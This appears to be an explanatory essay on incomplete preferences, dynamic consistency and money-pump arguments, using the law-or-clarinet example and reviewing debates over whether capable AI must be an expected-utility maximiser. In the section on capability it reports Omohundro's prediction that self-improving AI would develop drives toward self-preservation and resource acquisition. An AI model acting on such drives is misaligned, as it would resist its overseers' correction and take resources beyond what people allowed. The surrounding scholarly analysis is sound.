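# Incomplete preferences, dynamic consistency and money-pump arguments

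## What are incomplete preferences, and what is it to choose consistently over time?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, rules out such preferences by assuming that a rational agent can rank any two options, if only as a tie. Many philosophers and economists find this assumption too strong. Its defenders reply that an agent with unranked options can make a series of choices, each reasonable on its own, and end up with something it considers worse than what it could have had at the start. Whether this argument succeeds matters to decision theory and, more recently, to research on artificial intelligence, where some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will have complete preferences.

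### Law or the clarinet

The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it to introduce the subject. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B). Let A+ be the legal career with $1,000 more, and A− the legal career with $1,000 less, with everything else unchanged. The person likes money, so they prefer A+ to A and A to A−. But they have no preference between B and any of the three versions of the legal career.

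Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences using one basic relation, weak preference, where "X ≽ Y" means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers law to music (A ≻ B). If both hold, the agent is indifferent (A ~ B). If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, the term Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments*, his defence of the axioms of expected utility theory.

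Completeness is the axiom that, for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Transitivity is the axiom that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The person with the two careers violates completeness but satisfies transitivity.

How much completeness demands depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, completeness is satisfied automatically, because the person will end up doing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement about which option is more desirable, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. Somebody can then go to law school without ever having judged either law or music at least as good as the other, and their preferences are still incomplete after the choice.

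A gap is easy to confuse with a tie, since in both cases the agent might choose either option. Gustafsson remarks that if we relabelled every indifference of an agent with complete preferences as a gap, nothing practical would change. Gaps and ties differ only in how the agent's preferences respond to small changes to the options. He calls a version of option A a souring, written A−, if it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening, written A+, is certainly better in some such respect and otherwise the same.

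If the person were indifferent between A and B, then, since they prefer A+ to A, by transitivity they should also prefer A+ to B. The extra thousand should break the tie. But they don't prefer A+ to B, so they were not indifferent between A and B. Since they preferred neither career, their preferences have a gap there. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. The idea is older. A hint of it appears in Leonard Savage's work of 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

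The pattern appears in both trivial and grave choices. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield imagine someone torn between bowling and a picnic who learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is now slightly worse than it was, but the person is still torn. In their grave case, a person can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, and then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. The counselling would be welcome, but it doesn't settle the choice in favour of saving the father.

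Some changes to the options can close a gap. The person might well prefer a legal career with an extra million dollars to a career playing the clarinet. Gustafsson stipulates only that at least one of the two options can be made somewhat worse without closing the gap. He then makes the substantive assumption that if this is true of one option, it is also true of the other. He argues that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should make it perplexing from both directions. So if the person can't rank a slightly worse-paid legal career against music, there should also be a slightly worse musical career that they can't rank against law.

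### Why one utility function is not enough

A utility function u assigns a real number to each option. It represents an agent's preferences if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. In the career example, u(A+) must be greater than u(A), but no number works for B. If B gets the same number as A, to mark the lack of a preference between them, then u(B) is less than u(A+), and the function attributes to the person a preference for the better-paid legal career over B that they do not have. If B gets the same number as A+, then u(B) is greater than u(A), and the function wrongly attributes a preference for B over A. Any other number also fails, because any two real numbers are ordered, so the function would still rank B against A when the person does not. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the preferences exists if and only if they are complete and transitive.

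In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness by looking for a single function u such that u(X) > u(Y) whenever the agent prefers X to Y, without requiring the converse. For the careers, such a function could assign 10 to A, 11 to A+ and 10.5 to B. These numbers match every preference the person has, but they also place music above one legal career and below the other, although the person has no such preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, say that theorists turned to sets of functions because a set can fully characterise an incomplete ranking, while a single function of Aumann's kind does not.

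Two functions are enough here.

| Option | u₁, which leans toward law | u₂, which leans toward music |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 6 |
| A | 10 | 5 |
| A− | 9 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 10 |

X ≽ Y holds if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. The preference is strict if at least one function also gives X a higher number. Both functions put A+ above A and A above A−, so the person prefers A+ to A and A to A−. One function puts B above every legal career and the other puts it below, so the person has a gap between B and each of those careers. The person is indifferent between two options only if every function gives them equal numbers.

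*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) describes an incomplete preference as the rankings shared by every complete preference in a family.

Some economic decision makers are really several people, and each function in the family can then be one person's utility function. For a single person, it is more natural to treat each function as one way of filling in the missing judgements. Weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ also fill them in. With equal weights, law and music tie at 7.5 and A+ scores 8.5. With a weight of 0.3 on u₁, music scores 8.5 and A+ scores 7.5. Adding all such averages to the set changes none of the person's preferences, because any ranking shared by u₁ and u₂ also holds for their averages. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that incomplete preferences can be completed in at least one way that violates no other requirement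 of rationality.

The method also works for lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space (any finite list of prizes qualifies). They also showed that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. Most of the formal apparatus therefore survives without completeness, but the agent can no longer simply pick the option with the highest number.

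### Are there really gaps?

The usual argument for gaps in preferences starts from the plurality of values. Law and music offer different goods, and it would be odd if there were always a rate of exchange between them. Pluralism alone doesn't prove that gaps exist, since people do compare very different things, but it makes the examples easier to believe. Bales and colleagues add that our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes and a finite mind cannot keep a coherent set of preferences over all of them, so a theory meant for finite agents can't require it. Gustafsson has a decent answer. He suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank the options if one compared them, much as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers in its range without storing a list of sums. This removes the worry about storage but doesn't help the would-be clarinettist, who has compared the options and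 still has no ranking.

Sceptics about gaps explain the same examples differently. One career may be better without the person knowing which, or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and the two careers a borderline case. With a gap, it is false that law is at least as good as music, whereas on the vagueness reading it is neither true nor false. Espinoza objected in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish vagueness from a gap. John Broome argued that vagueness and gaps in value are incompatible, so we should give up the gaps. His proof depends on a "collapsing principle" about comparative words, to which several philosophers have since found counterexamples. Chang instead holds that law and music stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being "on a par".

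This distinction matters less for choices over time than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) observes that people often treat options as unrankable because working out a common measure would take too much effort, and that an apparent gap can cause the same trouble as a real one. Parity also causes this trouble.

Another weakness of the small improvement argument is that it relies on transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows exactly how much transitivity it needs. The argument can also use a slight worsening, since someone who is indifferent between A and B and prefers A to A− ought to prefer B to A−. It can even use a neutral change. In the paper's example, a music lover has no preference between a Bob Dylan concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, is indifferent between that concert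 and Dylan's next one, and yet prefers the next one to the opera. In each version, the conclusion follows if and only if a matching fragment of transitivity holds among the three options. For the extra $1,000, the fragment is that A+ ≻ A and A ~ B together imply A+ ≻ B.

Without that fragment, the person could be indifferent between A and B, indifferent between B and A+, and still prefer A+ to A. The ranking would then be complete and have no cycle of strict preferences, so the person would find one of the three careers at least as preferable as each of the others. An observer who knows only that the extra money didn't break the deadlock can't rule this out.

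van Hees and colleagues then consider a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency: if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. Anyone who meets this condition and shows the small-amendment pattern must have a gap somewhere. The complete ranking just described fails it, since A ~ B and B ~ A+ form a chain from A to A+, and the person strictly prefers A+ to A. From this the three authors draw a surprising moral, that the pattern may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete. That seems too comforting. Their condition removes loops containing a strict preference, but a money pump, a series of offers through which an agent ends up paying for what it could have kept for free, can also run on gaps without any loop.

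### Choosing in steps

Someone choosing among A, A+ and B cannot pick the best career if "best" means at least as preferable as every other, because A+ and B are unranked against each other. The usual substitute is maximality, which lets an agent choose an option if it strictly prefers no other available option. Maximality permits A+ and B and forbids A. Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that rationality requires at least this much when outcomes are certain. But Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, and she doesn't count the mere absence of a better option as one.

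A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices, with a node for each point of choice and a branch for each option there. Suppose a law firm makes the person an offer, A, which lapses on Monday evening. If they let it lapse, they will choose on Friday between an orchestra's offer, B, and a second offer from the firm, A−, which pays $1,000 less than A. They know all of this on Monday.

A plan specifies what to choose at every node the agent might reach while following it. This tree allows three.

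| Plan | Monday | Friday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | accept | no choice left | A |
| Wait for music | decline | join the orchestra | B |
| Wait for law | decline | join the firm | A− |

The plan "wait for law" is dominated because the person prefers the result of another available plan, "accept at once". "Wait for music" is not dominated, since there is a gap between A and B. Applied to whole plans, maximality therefore permits either accepting at once or waiting for music.

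Backward induction works through the tree from the end. The agent predicts what it would choose at the last node and treats that prediction as fixed when it decides at the node before. A different person, who prefers even the worse-paid legal career to music, would join the firm on Friday. Declining on Monday would therefore amount to choosing A− over A, so they accept at once. Backward induction assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree still reachable from it.

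Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such trees. A naive chooser considers all the available plans and starts on one with an acceptable result, without asking whether they will later abandon it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates this with myopic choice, but Gustafsson reserves "myopic" for agents who judge each choice as if it were the only one they would ever make.) A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices by backward induction and chooses accordingly. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where reconsidering the remaining options would allow a different choice. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have defended versions of resolute choice, though philosophers dispute whether it is rational.

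The story of Ulysses and the sirens shows the difference between naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. Ulysses would most like to sail past the island unbound, hear the singing and go home, but he foresees that once he hears it he will want to stay. A naive Ulysses sails unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. A resolute Ulysses, if such a person is possible, sails unbound and goes home despite the singing.

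In the tree with the two careers, the naive chooser may decline A on Monday with the orchestra in mind. By Friday A is no longer available, and maximality permits both A− and B, so the naive chooser, who starts afresh, may join the firm after all. A resolute chooser who declined A for the sake of music joins the orchestra. The sophisticated chooser has a harder problem than Ulysses did, because they can't predict from their preferences alone what they will do on Friday. Backward induction therefore gives them no single result to use on Monday.

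An agent is dynamically consistent when the plans it finds acceptable at the start agree with the continuations it finds acceptable later. Ulysses is inconsistent because his preferences change on the way. The person choosing between law and music can be inconsistent even if their preferences never change, because maximality forbids the plan of waiting for law on Monday but permits the choice that completes that plan on Friday.

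## Why is avoiding foreseeably worse sequences taken as a mark of a capable agent?

The person who lets the law firm's offer lapse on Monday and joins the firm on Friday has given up $1,000 for nothing, although they knew on Monday what would happen on Friday. Decision theorists usually ask whether such a person was irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence have focused instead on capability, and claim that a highly capable machine would never do this. They conclude that advanced AI systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility, with complete preferences and everything else the theory requires.

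### From waste to utility functions

A machine that can redesign itself and notices that it is wasting resources has a reason, given its own goals, to fix the cause. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) therefore argued that self-improvement would lead such machines to converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He also predicted that they would show four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. The drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources explain why people worried about AI took an interest in the argument.

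Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the argument its best-known form. His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a slice of mushroom and pay a penny to switch to pineapple. They then switch to onion and back to mushroom, both for free. They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the original slice would have been strictly better.

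The same reasoning applies to exchange rates. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades all the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. However much she likes oranges, she did badly as long as she likes apples at all. She gave four apples for each orange she bought and got two or three for each one she sold, and no single exchange rate justifies all three trades. If every good has a consistent price in terms of every other, Yudkowsky adds, we might as well express all the prices in one abstract unit and call it utility.

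He brings in probability by adapting a case from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference implies that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second implies that 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which doubles to 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function satisfies both.

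Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a switch. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets nothing or gets to play, and the switch determines whether playing means the certain million or the 90% chance of five million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the riskier prize. If the toss goes their way, they pay another penny to move it back. They would have done better to leave the switch alone, however the coin landed. But this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, because a person who predicted the second payment would see that the first buys nothing and would make neither.

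Yudkowsky generalises from such cases that more capable agents waste less of what they want, and that an agent that wastes nothing in these ways will look as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so he mostly claims that a powerful machine will look coherent to humans, who won't be clever enough to catch its inconsistencies. He concedes in a footnote that the essay gives only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He refers the reader to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

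None of these examples contains a preferential gap. Yudkowsky counts six consistent ways to rank the three toppings, and more if we allow ties. But a person could prefer onions to mushrooms and have no ranking of pineapple against either. These preferences are incomplete, but they contain no circle and never compel the person to go round one, so removing circles is not enough to get a utility function.

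### Sure losses and foreseeable ones

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, suggests that a capably goal-directed agent avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off. He distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this condition. An agent meets the weak version, and is unexploitable, if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It meets the strong version, and is opportunistic, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. He calls an agent that meets both conditions invulnerable. Opportunism implies unexploitability, so every opportunistic agent is invulnerable.

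The person who declines A on Monday and takes A− on Friday accepts a sure loss they could have avoided by joining the orchestra. If the firm instead offers A on Monday and lets anyone who waits choose between A+ and music on Friday, a person who takes A passes up a sure gain of $1,000. They might do this because they expect to choose music on Friday and have no preference between music and A.

Anyone who argues from capability has to say which condition a capable agent will meet. A weak condition rules out only losses that the agent's preferences force on it. An agent can meet this condition and keep its preference gaps unless somebody finds a money pump that forces it through every step, and Gustafsson has proposed one. A strong condition also rules out losses that the agent's preferences merely permit, which requires a choice rule stricter than maximality, such as the one Petersen proposes.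 The strong condition is closer to what we ordinarily mean by competence. We wouldn't think much of a fund manager whose rules allowed them to throw away clients' money, even if the rules never forced them to.

The word "foreseeably" excludes losses that come from ignorance. Suppose the person wrongly believes that waiting leads only to the orchestra. They take A on Monday and then hear about A+. They have missed $1,000, but their preferences are not to blame. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between law and music could make the same choice and regret it in the same way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a similar allowance for poor reasoning. If an agent can't predict its own later choices by backward induction, a loss may show only that it reasons badly. The word also excludes bad luck. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a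 fire ends up poorer than if they hadn't bought it, but they couldn't have known this when they paid.

This makes the test fair to the agent but harder to apply. Real agents seldom know every offer they will get, so when one loses something, an observer has to work out whether its preferences or its information caused the loss.

### What the theorems prove

In 2023 Thornley objected that the argument from capability relies on theorems that do not exist. The argument moves from "capable agents don't pursue dominated strategies" to "capable agents maximise expected utility". This step requires a theorem that any agent we cannot represent as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Writers on AI had cited "coherence theorems" as if they established this, but Thornley examined the cited results and found that none did.

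| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | The agent acts as if maximising expected utility, using the probabilities given in the lotteries |
| Savage | Preferences over acts satisfy a longer list of axioms, including completeness | The agent acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities |
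| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy another list, again including completeness | The agent acts as if it had probabilities and degrees of desirability |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | It is open to a guaranteed loss if those degrees of belief violate the probability axioms |
| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They have the same structure as probabilities |
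| Complete class | The agent has complete and transitive preferences over what each action yields in each circumstance | Its policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and any third prospect Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The Allais preferences violate this axiom. Their continuity axiom requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The theorem holds in both directions, so we cannot represent an agent with a preferential gap as an expected-utility maximiser. But the theorem is not about losses, so it doesn't follow that the agent will ever lose anything.

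They also play no part in Savage's theorem or Bolker and Jeffrey's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the agent's probabilities as given, and Savage improved on this by deriving them from the agent's preferences. Jeffrey's theory drops the distinction between acts and outcomes and has the agent rank propositions. If X and Y exclude each other, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. All three theorems assume that the agent's ranking is complete.

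Dutch book arguments do involve losses. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. We ask them for one apple and promise 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. By their own figures the deal is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they hand over a whole apple and get back 0.8 whatever happens. A related argument shows that people who don't update their beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule, can also be led into a sure loss. In both arguments the person's beliefs are at fault. The would-be clarinettist can have faultless probabilities and still have no ranking of law against music. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs, and it doesn't involve losses.

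Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. A policy specifies what an agent does given what it observes. Suppose the weather will be either wet or dry, so each policy has two scores. If we plot the policies as points on a graph and let the agent randomise between them, the available policies fill the region between the points. A policy is undominated if no other policy in the region scores at least as well in both kinds of weather and better in one, so undominated policies lie along the upper right-hand edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives a positive weight to each kind of weather. The policy at that point has the highest weighted average score of all the available policies, so an agent that follows it acts as if it were maximising expected utility with those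 weights as its probabilities.

But we can plot the policy only if each outcome has a single score. For the person choosing between law and music, we have two utility functions, one favoring law and the other favoring music, and neither alone represents their preferences. Wald's theorem assumes that each outcome has a single score, which is the point in dispute.

Omohundro had promised to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, without such assumptions. Thornley replied that the derivation ignores completeness. It removes circular preferences and then treats the remaining preferences as a complete ranking, a mistake illustrated by the pizza-eater with no view on pineapple.

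Gustafsson makes a more serious attempt to supply what the theorems lack, using money-pump arguments to try to show that violating an axiom leads to a loss. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. *Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper on building AI systems with absolute prohibitions, also notes that the other money pumps need completeness as a premise. So if the money pump for completeness fails, the others do too. Thornley thinks it does fail, because an agent with incomplete preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

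### Relevant results without the theorem

Several people replied that Thornley was objecting to a phrase. Yudkowsky's essay loosely describes coherence theorems as showing that agents that avoid defeating their own aims, in some specified sense, have some specified coherence property. The Dutch book results and Wald's theorem are coherence theorems by that standard. Every theorem has assumptions, and people who summarise one in English leave some of them out. Nobody denies that there are impossibility theorems about voting just because people can dispute Kenneth Arrow's assumptions.

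One critic offered a small theorem. For any two states of the world, let a number represent how much an agent would pay to move from the first to the second, with a negative number meaning that the agent would have to be paid. Suppose no round trip has a positive total price. Then if the agent would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the round trip would have a positive total. This proves that an agent immune to money pumps has a coherence property. But the critic acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because every pair of states gets a number. Thornley accepted the theorem and answered that it only rules out paying to go around in a circle.

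A bolder reply is meant to complete Wald's theorem. On this reply, if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent won't object. But an agent that would rather not lose money has a reason to object when it can see where the swap leads. The reply works only if the agent has to accept the swap, and having no preference between the goods merely permits it to accept.

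Thornley was right on the main point, since nobody produced a theorem that gets from avoiding dominated strategies to expected utility without assuming completeness. But the theorems still matter, as his critics said, because they show what a capable agent will look like if its preferences are complete. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, keeps the older language and presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem, though it accurately describes the theorem as deriving utility maximisation from axioms about preferences. It also gives another kind of reason to expect agents to maximise utility, which includes the fact that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective.

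### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation anyway?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, addresses this question by reconstructing the argument from two premises, both of which he rejects. The first is that agents who violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are open to a guaranteed loss. The second is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as cognitively capable as people, will not be open to such a loss.

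Bales finds the first premise weakest for continuity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but refuse every gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may seem strange, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so there is no guaranteed loss. Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the argument for completeness. He suspects that the money pump works for his purposes, though he doesn't argue the point. They may differ because Bales wants to predict what machines will do and so, like many economists, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which leaves less room for incomplete preferences.

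Bales's case against the second premise starts with companies, which compete ruthlessly even though their boards decide by majority vote, a method that can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies have not abandoned voting as a result. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because more intelligent creatures have more complicated preferences to keep consistent. He calls these points "handwavey", and a board of directors is a poor model of a single machine. But they do show that strong competition can leave this particular flaw in place for a long time.

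He thinks this is because immunity brings little benefit and takes resources to achieve. A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm until somebody exploits it, which requires knowing about the flaw and having the right goods to offer. Most real exploitation works in other ways, such as when fraudsters lie or investors profit from knowing more about the market than others do. An AI with perfectly coherent preferences could still fall victim to either, so its developers might do better to put their effort into teaching it finance. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an agent with limited resources may do better by not maximising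 expected utility at all.

Bales has another argument about cost, which works for circular preferences but less well for gaps. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and trains a successor that has no circular preferences and prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the first AI's preferences. Now suppose the first AI has a gap between law and music, and its successor slightly prefers music. The successor might pay $500 to swap a legal career for a musical one. The first AI has no preference between a legal career and a musical career with $500 less, so the swap is not clearly worse by its preferences.

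Bales ends up with a weaker claim, that pressure to make AI systems competent will push them towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations they often meet and where others might exploit them. This is much easier to believe. It is also compatible with incomplete preferences, because an agent could come close to maximising expected utility and still have incomplete preferences where nobody could profit from them.

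### When any behaviour counts as preferred

Bales argues that knowing an AI will maximise expected utility tells us nothing, on its own, about what it will do. Suppose somebody starts with an apple, pays a penny to trade it for a banana, pays another to trade that for a carrot, and pays a third to get an apple back. Their preferences need not be circular, because they may value a banana at noon above an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock above a banana at one o'clock, and an apple at two above a carrot at two. Whatever an agent does, we can assign positive utility to doing exactly that and zero to everything else, and the agent then counts as maximising expected utility.

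Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same point with a robot that does nothing but twitch. If it prefers histories of the universe in which it twitches at every moment, it maximises its preferences perfectly. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also observes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour once it applies to histories of actions. This difficulty affects the ban on foreseeable losses as much as expected utility. If an agent's preferences can be about whole histories, the pizza-eater who paid a penny to go round in a circle may have wanted to go round in a circle, in which case they lost nothing.

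Some agents with preferences about their own actions are more useful than the twitching robot. Suppose a program copies a ruthless profit-seeking trader whenever the trader's next move is legal, makes no trade when it isn't, and assigns a utility of 1 to doing this and 0 to anything else. It maximises expected utility and may trade very well, but it has a built-in prohibition on illegal trades. Similarly, a chess engine that considers only legal moves can beat any human without trying to hack its opponent's computer. So even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will have the drives Omohundro predicted. For that, they also need to care about the state of the world at large, far enough ahead that resources and survival are worth pursuing. People may well build such agents, because they are useful or because training tends to produce them, but that is a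 prediction about engineering that no coherence theorem establishes.

The condition has content only if we restrict what the preferences are about. They must concern results that the agent could reach by more than one route, such as which career it has and how much money, and the agent must not care which route it took. It must also care about whatever it pays with. Preferences can still depend on dates. Somebody who likes fish on Fridays and beef on Sundays may pay to change their order twice a week for the rest of their life without being exploited. But suppose that for dinner next Friday they prefer fish to beef, beef to lamb and lamb to fish. They swap a fish voucher for a lamb voucher, swap that for a beef voucher, and then pay a dollar to get the fish voucher back. They will eat the dinner they were going to eat anyway and have a dollar less. They could defend the trades only by saying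 that they enjoy trading vouchers.

Yudkowsky's examples satisfy this restriction because he says at the start what his characters want. Alice wants more fruit of every kind, and we judge her trades by that. With a real AI system, we have to find out or reasonably guess what it wants. Bales suggests looking at how developers train current systems, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple utility functions. *Absolutist AI* gives a reason for caution about such guesses. Its proposed training method rewards a system for more than the outcomes it brings about, whereas the argument from capability assumes that training rewards only outcomes. The argument therefore requires quite a lot of knowledge about future machines, although it seemed to require almost none.

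By stipulation, the person choosing between law and music satisfies the restriction, because they care about their career and salary and not about what they turned down on Monday. If they had enjoyed the suspense of waiting until Friday enough to pay $1,000 for it, their choices would not be open to criticism.

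## How do incomplete preferences lead to a foreseeably worse sequence?

The person who let the law firm's offer lapse on Monday and joined the firm on Friday lost $1,000 without acting against their preferences on either day. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the same structure using two trades and calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. Suppose the person holds A, a contract with the firm. A recruiter offers to swap it for B, a contract with the orchestra. If the person accepts, the recruiter will offer to swap B for A−, the firm's contract with $1,000 less. The person knows about both offers from the start.

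### Two trades that go wrong

Suppose the person judges each trade as if it were the only one. They have no preference between A and B, so maximality permits them to keep A or take B. If they take B, they have no preference between B and A− either, so maximality permits them to keep B or take A−. If they make both trades, they have swapped A for A−.

Looking ahead doesn't prevent this. A naive chooser can make the first trade with the orchestra in mind and then make the second, just as they could wait for the orchestra on Monday and then join the firm on Friday.

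In each trade, the person compares the orchestra's contract with a legal one and has no preference between them. The loss appears only when we compare the contract they started with and the one they ended up with. Gustafsson thinks they should regret the first trade. In the second they gave up B, which they don't prefer to A−, but in the first they gave up A, which they do. They could also have seen the danger. The first trade might lead to something worse than A and could not lead to anything they prefer to A, so he concludes that they should refuse it. (He later turns this caution against the agent in his Precaution Money Pump.)

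In the single-sweetening case, the recruiter's second offer is A+, the legal contract with $1,000 more. The person can keep A, or swap it for B and then either keep B or swap it for A+. Maximality permits B and A+ but rules out A, so here the mistake is refusing the first trade. Someone who judges that trade in isolation may well refuse it and keep A when they could have had A+.

Looking ahead does help here. A naive chooser sees that A+ is available, rules out A and makes the first trade. They may then keep B or take A+, and either way they prefer none of the available options to what they end up with. Gustafsson's caution also favours trading, because the first trade might lead to something better than A and can't lead to anything worse.

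### Why A− becomes permissible

Write C(S) for the options that maximality permits from a menu S, where a menu is a set of available options. In the single-souring case,

C({A, B, A−}) = {A, B}

C({B, A−}) = {B, A−}

A is the only option on the longer menu that the person prefers to A−. Once A is gone, no remaining option is preferred to A−, so maximality permits choosing it. The person's preferences stay the same throughout.

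This pattern violates a condition on choice that the economist Amartya Sen called property beta. Suppose an agent is willing to choose either X or Y from a menu, and we then add more options. Beta requires that if the agent is still willing to choose one of X and Y, it is also willing to choose the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of friends who can walk to three restaurants and are torn between two of them. They then discover that they have a car and can reach two more. If they are still willing to choose one of their two favourites, beta requires that they be willing to choose the other too.

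The person with the contracts is willing to choose either B or A− when those are the only options. When we add A, they are still willing to choose B but no longer A−. The single-sweetening case violates beta in the same way. The person is willing to choose either option from {A, B}, but when we add A+, they are still willing to choose B but no longer A.

Complete and transitive preferences can't produce this pattern. A short proof in *Choice functions and hard choices* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2021) shows why. Suppose an agent chooses only options it finds at least as preferable as everything else on the menu. Suppose also that it would choose X or Y from a short menu, and would also choose X from a longer one.

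1. Y ≽ X, because the agent would choose Y from the short menu, which contains X.
2. X ≽ Z for every option Z on the longer menu, because the agent would choose X from it.
3. By transitivity, Y ≽ Z for every Z on the longer menu, so the agent would choose Y from it as well.

If preferences are complete, maximality permits exactly the options that this rule does, so the proof covers maximality too. If preferences are incomplete, the proof fails at its first step. Maximality permits A− alongside B because the person doesn't prefer B to A−. It would follow that they find A− at least as preferable as B if their preferences were complete, but not otherwise. The proof also needs transitivity, since someone who was indifferent between A and B and between B and A−, but preferred A to A−, would have complete preferences and still violate beta in the same way.

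The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, stating that maximality satisfies beta only if preferences are complete and transitive. This is slightly too strong. Suppose an agent has a gap between X and Y but ranks every other option the same way against both. Any added option that rules out X also rules out Y, so this gap never causes a violation. Violations arise when a gap remains after one option is soured or sweetened, as the gap between law and music does.

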